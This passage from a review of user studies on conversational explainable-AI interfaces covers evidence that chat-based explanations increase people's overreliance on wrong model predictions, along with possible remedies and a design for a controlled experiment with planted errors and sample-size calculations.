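Feustel and colleagues expected such arguments to make good predictions more convincing and to expose bad ones. Overall, the arguments made people agree more with the predictions and find them more plausible, though the effect varied between credit and diabetes predictions. They warn that well-structured arguments may lead people to accept wrong decisions uncritically. They mainly measured how much people agreed with the predictions and how plausible they found them, which doesn't show whether a person would act on a particular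 wrong prediction.

### Relying on the model

The largest of these studies directly examined how people respond to wrong predictions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first judged each applicant on their own, then saw a tabular model's prediction and could change their decision. The model was right 70% of the time.

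Everyone saw the predictions, but the five groups got different explanations. One group got none, and another had a dashboard with five explanation tools. The other three used the same tools through a chat:

- In the *button chat*, users chose from ready-made questions.
- The *evaluative chat* also drew their attention to the three features they had said mattered most to their own decision.
- The *agent*, built on GPT-4, let them type anything.

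Two measures show whether people relied on the model appropriately. *Correct AI reliance* is how often people switched to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. *Correct self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. Both are proportions, so someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

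| Group | Agreement with the model | Correct AI reliance | Correct self-reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Button chat | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Evaluative chat | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Agent | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Every explanation interface made people agree with the model more, including when the model was wrong. When participants had first answered correctly and the model's prediction was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations and 11% of the time with the agent. The rate with the agent was also significantly lower than with the dashboard. The difference between the dashboard and the button chat could be due to chance.

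The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Every group scored below the 70% they would have reached by accepting every prediction. Participants spent an average of 22 minutes on the study without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the chat agent.

Each person's self-reliance score is rough, because the model was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. The comparison with the agent is also less secure than the others, because the researchers added that group as a follow-up that wasn't in the plan they registered before collecting data.

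The study found no significant difference between the dashboard, the button chat and the evaluative chat on any measure of understanding. Its abstract nevertheless reports that chat gave people a better understanding of the model than the dashboard did.

The agent group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the one objective measure. For this measure, He and colleagues asked participants which three features had most influenced their decision and compared the answers with the model's SHAP ranking. The comparison measures whether people decided for the same reasons as the model, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly. Disagreement can't explain much of the agent group's result, though, since its members agreed with 89% of the predictions. They seem to have adopted the model's answers but not its reasons. Errors in the agent's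 descriptions of the SHAP values may also have contributed.

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) looked at who might be most at risk of overreliance. Its chat interface used GPT-4 Turbo to turn counterfactuals from a tabular model of heart-disease risk into health advice. Of the 34 participants, 14 had little or no experience with chatbots and 20 had some. The experienced group scored about 19% higher on tasks such as finding out how a patient could lower their risk.

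Thirteen of the 20 experienced users (65%) checked the advice against the interface's charts, compared with 4 of the 14 novices (29%). This difference is uncertain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Novices also asked fewer follow-up questions, and often just thanked the chatbot. Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of overreliance in this behavior, but acknowledge that they did not measure overreliance. They found no false advice in the conversations, so accepting the chatbot's replies may not have misled anyone. The study had no comparison interface, so it can't show whether the chat made novices less careful.

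### The illusion of understanding

He and colleagues think overreliance comes from an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand a complex system better than they do. An explanation may make users feel they understand the system whether or not they learn anything from it, and a fluent conversation may strengthen that feeling.

Their data fit this account. Participants who thought they understood the model better, or found the explanations more useful, tended to be more overreliant. But a correlation doesn't establish which came first, and people who trust technology in general may both feel that they understand the model and follow its advice. In the same study, people's general tendency to trust automated systems was related to both.

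Other studies also found that people are poor judges of their own understanding and can rate it too high or too low. In Hong and Roth's test with GPT-4, explanations raised participants' confidence much more than their accuracy. In Kölmel and colleagues' laboratory, students rated their own understanding highest with fixed settings, at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, and lowest with sliders, at 3.1, although they understood the model about equally well. Participants who asked questions in Mindlin and colleagues' study understood the model better but did not feel that they did.

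None of these studies tested the illusion directly. A researcher could do so by asking people to rate their understanding, predict the model's output for some difficult cases, and then rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell sharply, the first ones were probably inflated.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict one another, but they set different tasks and compared chat or user control with different alternatives.

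| Study | Explained model | Compared with | Participants' task | Result for chat or user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Tabular | Dashboard | Look up answers | Faster and much more accurate |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Image | Reading alone | Choose the best network | More accurate |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Image | Reading alone; a weaker chatbot | Choose the best network | More accurate |
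| Mindlin and colleagues | Tabular | Report with the same explanations | Predict the model's output | More accurate |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Tabular | Fixed or random settings | Work out how the model decides | No clear difference |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Tabular | Fixed questions and answers | Find and correct errors | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues | Tabular | No explanation; dashboard | Decide on loans | No clear gain in accuracy; more overreliance |

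Chat helps most when the difficulty is finding the right tool. TalkToModel's users typed a question, while dashboard users had to work through menus to reach the screen that showed the correct answer. In the loan study, participants who had found the explanation still had to judge whether the model was right about a particular applicant, and a SHAP chart doesn't show that.

The amount of information each group receives also affects the comparison. Chat has an advantage over rereading the same material because it can answer questions that the material leaves open. The participants in the 2023 image study mostly asked about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is and how the explanation method works. Kruschel and colleagues gave their comparison group written answers to common questions and did not detect an advantage for chat. A good help page might therefore provide much of the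 benefit at lower cost, though their pilot was too small to settle this.

Mindlin and colleagues' result doesn't fit this account, because their static report contained the same explanations as the chat. Reading everything at once may have overwhelmed people, or choosing a question may have made them think harder about the answer. Neither group could type, so the benefit came from asking one question at a time and didn't depend on free conversation or a language model.

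Explanations also had different effects on reliance in the two studies where people could correct the model. The bike-rental participants were more accurate than their model, but the loan participants were not. Those predicting rentals knew that the model was inaccurate, had practised with feedback and could enter a number between the model's prediction and their own. Those deciding on loans could only say yes or no. When they disagreed with the model, they had to choose between its answer and their own, and their final answers were right about half the time.

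### Remedies for overreliance

A common suggestion is to ask users for their own judgement before showing the prediction, so that they have something to compare it with. All five groups in the loan study did this, and the explanation groups were still overreliant. People using the agent switched from correct answers they had already recorded to wrong ones. Asking first is therefore not enough by itself. It may still help, but the study can't settle this because it had no group that saw the predictions straight away.

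The evaluative chat also reminded people of the reasons they had given. For example, if an applicant's income had mattered most to a participant, the chat offered to show how income affected the model's predictions, or pointed out where the participant's reasons differed from the factors behind those predictions. These reminders did not significantly change trust or reliance. Correct self-reliance was 0.26 with the evaluative chat and 0.23 with the button chat.

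Stronger interventions have reduced overreliance in other settings. He and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues used *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people think before they accept advice, and a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and Yin used a tutorial about an AI system's limitations. Neither experiment used a conversational interface. The interventions may also work in one, but a chat that answers every doubt fluently could weaken them.

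Letting users practise on cases where the model fails is also promising. Participants in the bike-rental study saw the true answer after each practice example, and they later outperformed the model. Since everyone got this practice, the study can't show how much it helped. An interface for the film classifier could start with ten labelled reviews, including some that the classifier gets wrong.

Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend warning new users that chatbots make things up. Some experienced users in their study said they were wary for this reason, and they tested the chatbot with follow-up or unrelated questions. The researchers did not test whether a warning would make novices do the same.

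Suggested questions may help less than designers hope. Four people who tried an early version of the heart-disease interface wanted help starting the conversation, so the team added opening questions. Only 4 of the 34 participants in the main study used them. If people ignore suggestions, designers can't count on them to run a test such as replacing "superb". Although none of these studies tried it, the interface could run the test itself and include the result in its reply: "Replacing 'superb' with 'dull' changes the prediction to negative, but replacing 'acting' with 'popcorn' does not."

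He and colleagues also propose that a reply should sound as convincing as the prediction is trustworthy. For example, if a film review classifier is often wrong about sarcasm, the interface might display a warning whenever a review looks sarcastic. This would require information about where the model fails, and anyone who had that information might prefer to fix the model.

### Designing a sound test

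A team that wants to test a chat interface for the film classifier could assign people at random to four groups. All would see the classifier's predictions, and three would also get explanations:

1. No explanations.
2. All the explanations on one page.
3. The same explanations behind clickable questions.
4. The same explanations through free chat.

Detecting overreliance requires the group without explanations. If the loan study had compared only the dashboard and the button chat, it would have found correct self-reliance of 0.29 and 0.23, but not that both were far below the level without explanations. Comparing the page with the clickable questions would show the effect of asking, and comparing the clickable questions with free chat would show the combined effect of typing and the language model's replies.

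When a study compares free chat with a page, it is hard to give both groups the same information, because chat users can ask for things that the page doesn't contain. One solution is to pair each person in the page group with someone in the chat group and show the page user the same tool results that their partner received. Any remaining difference between the groups would then come from the conversation.

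The team also needs *planted errors*, so that it knows in advance what users should notice. It already knows that the classifier labels sarcastic praise positive, so the test reviews should include some that the classifier gets wrong for this reason. They should also include some that it gets right, because otherwise people who reject every prediction would look like careful users. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that making half of their practice examples bad may have distorted participants' view of the model, and they plan to use a more realistic error rate in their full study.

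The team should also include some explanations that are deliberately wrong. None of the studies above deliberately gave users a misleading explanation of a prediction. The team could reverse the sign of one attribution score, or explain the popcorn review's prediction with the rationale about praise for the acting. This would help show whether people accept an explanation because it is accurate or because it sounds right. The team should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

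The main measures should be objective. A test of understanding would have people predict the classifier's label for new reviews, including ones where its rule gives a different label from common sense. A test of error detection would have them identify which kinds of review it gets wrong. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are also worth collecting, but they can't replace these tests.

To assess reliance, the team should report both of He and colleagues' measures and their sum. Someone who switches to the model's answer at random 60% of the time will score about 0.60 for correct AI reliance and 0.40 for correct self-reliance. The two scores add up to 1 however often a person switches at random, so only a sum above 1 shows that people can tell good predictions from bad ones. In the loan study, the sum was 0.92 without explanations and 0.59 with the agent. These sums are rough because each person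 saw so few wrong predictions, and they would be too low if the researchers gave a zero to participants who never faced the relevant kind of case.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the loan study, σ for correct self-reliance was about 0.4. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 64 people per group, roughly the number that He and colleagues had. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 256. Having each person judge more of the classifier's mistakes would make the scores less noisy and reduce the number needed.

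If the explained model is a language model, its answers to the same question can vary, which also limits how well anyone can predict them. The team should estimate that limit by rerunning the test questions, as Mayne and colleagues did.
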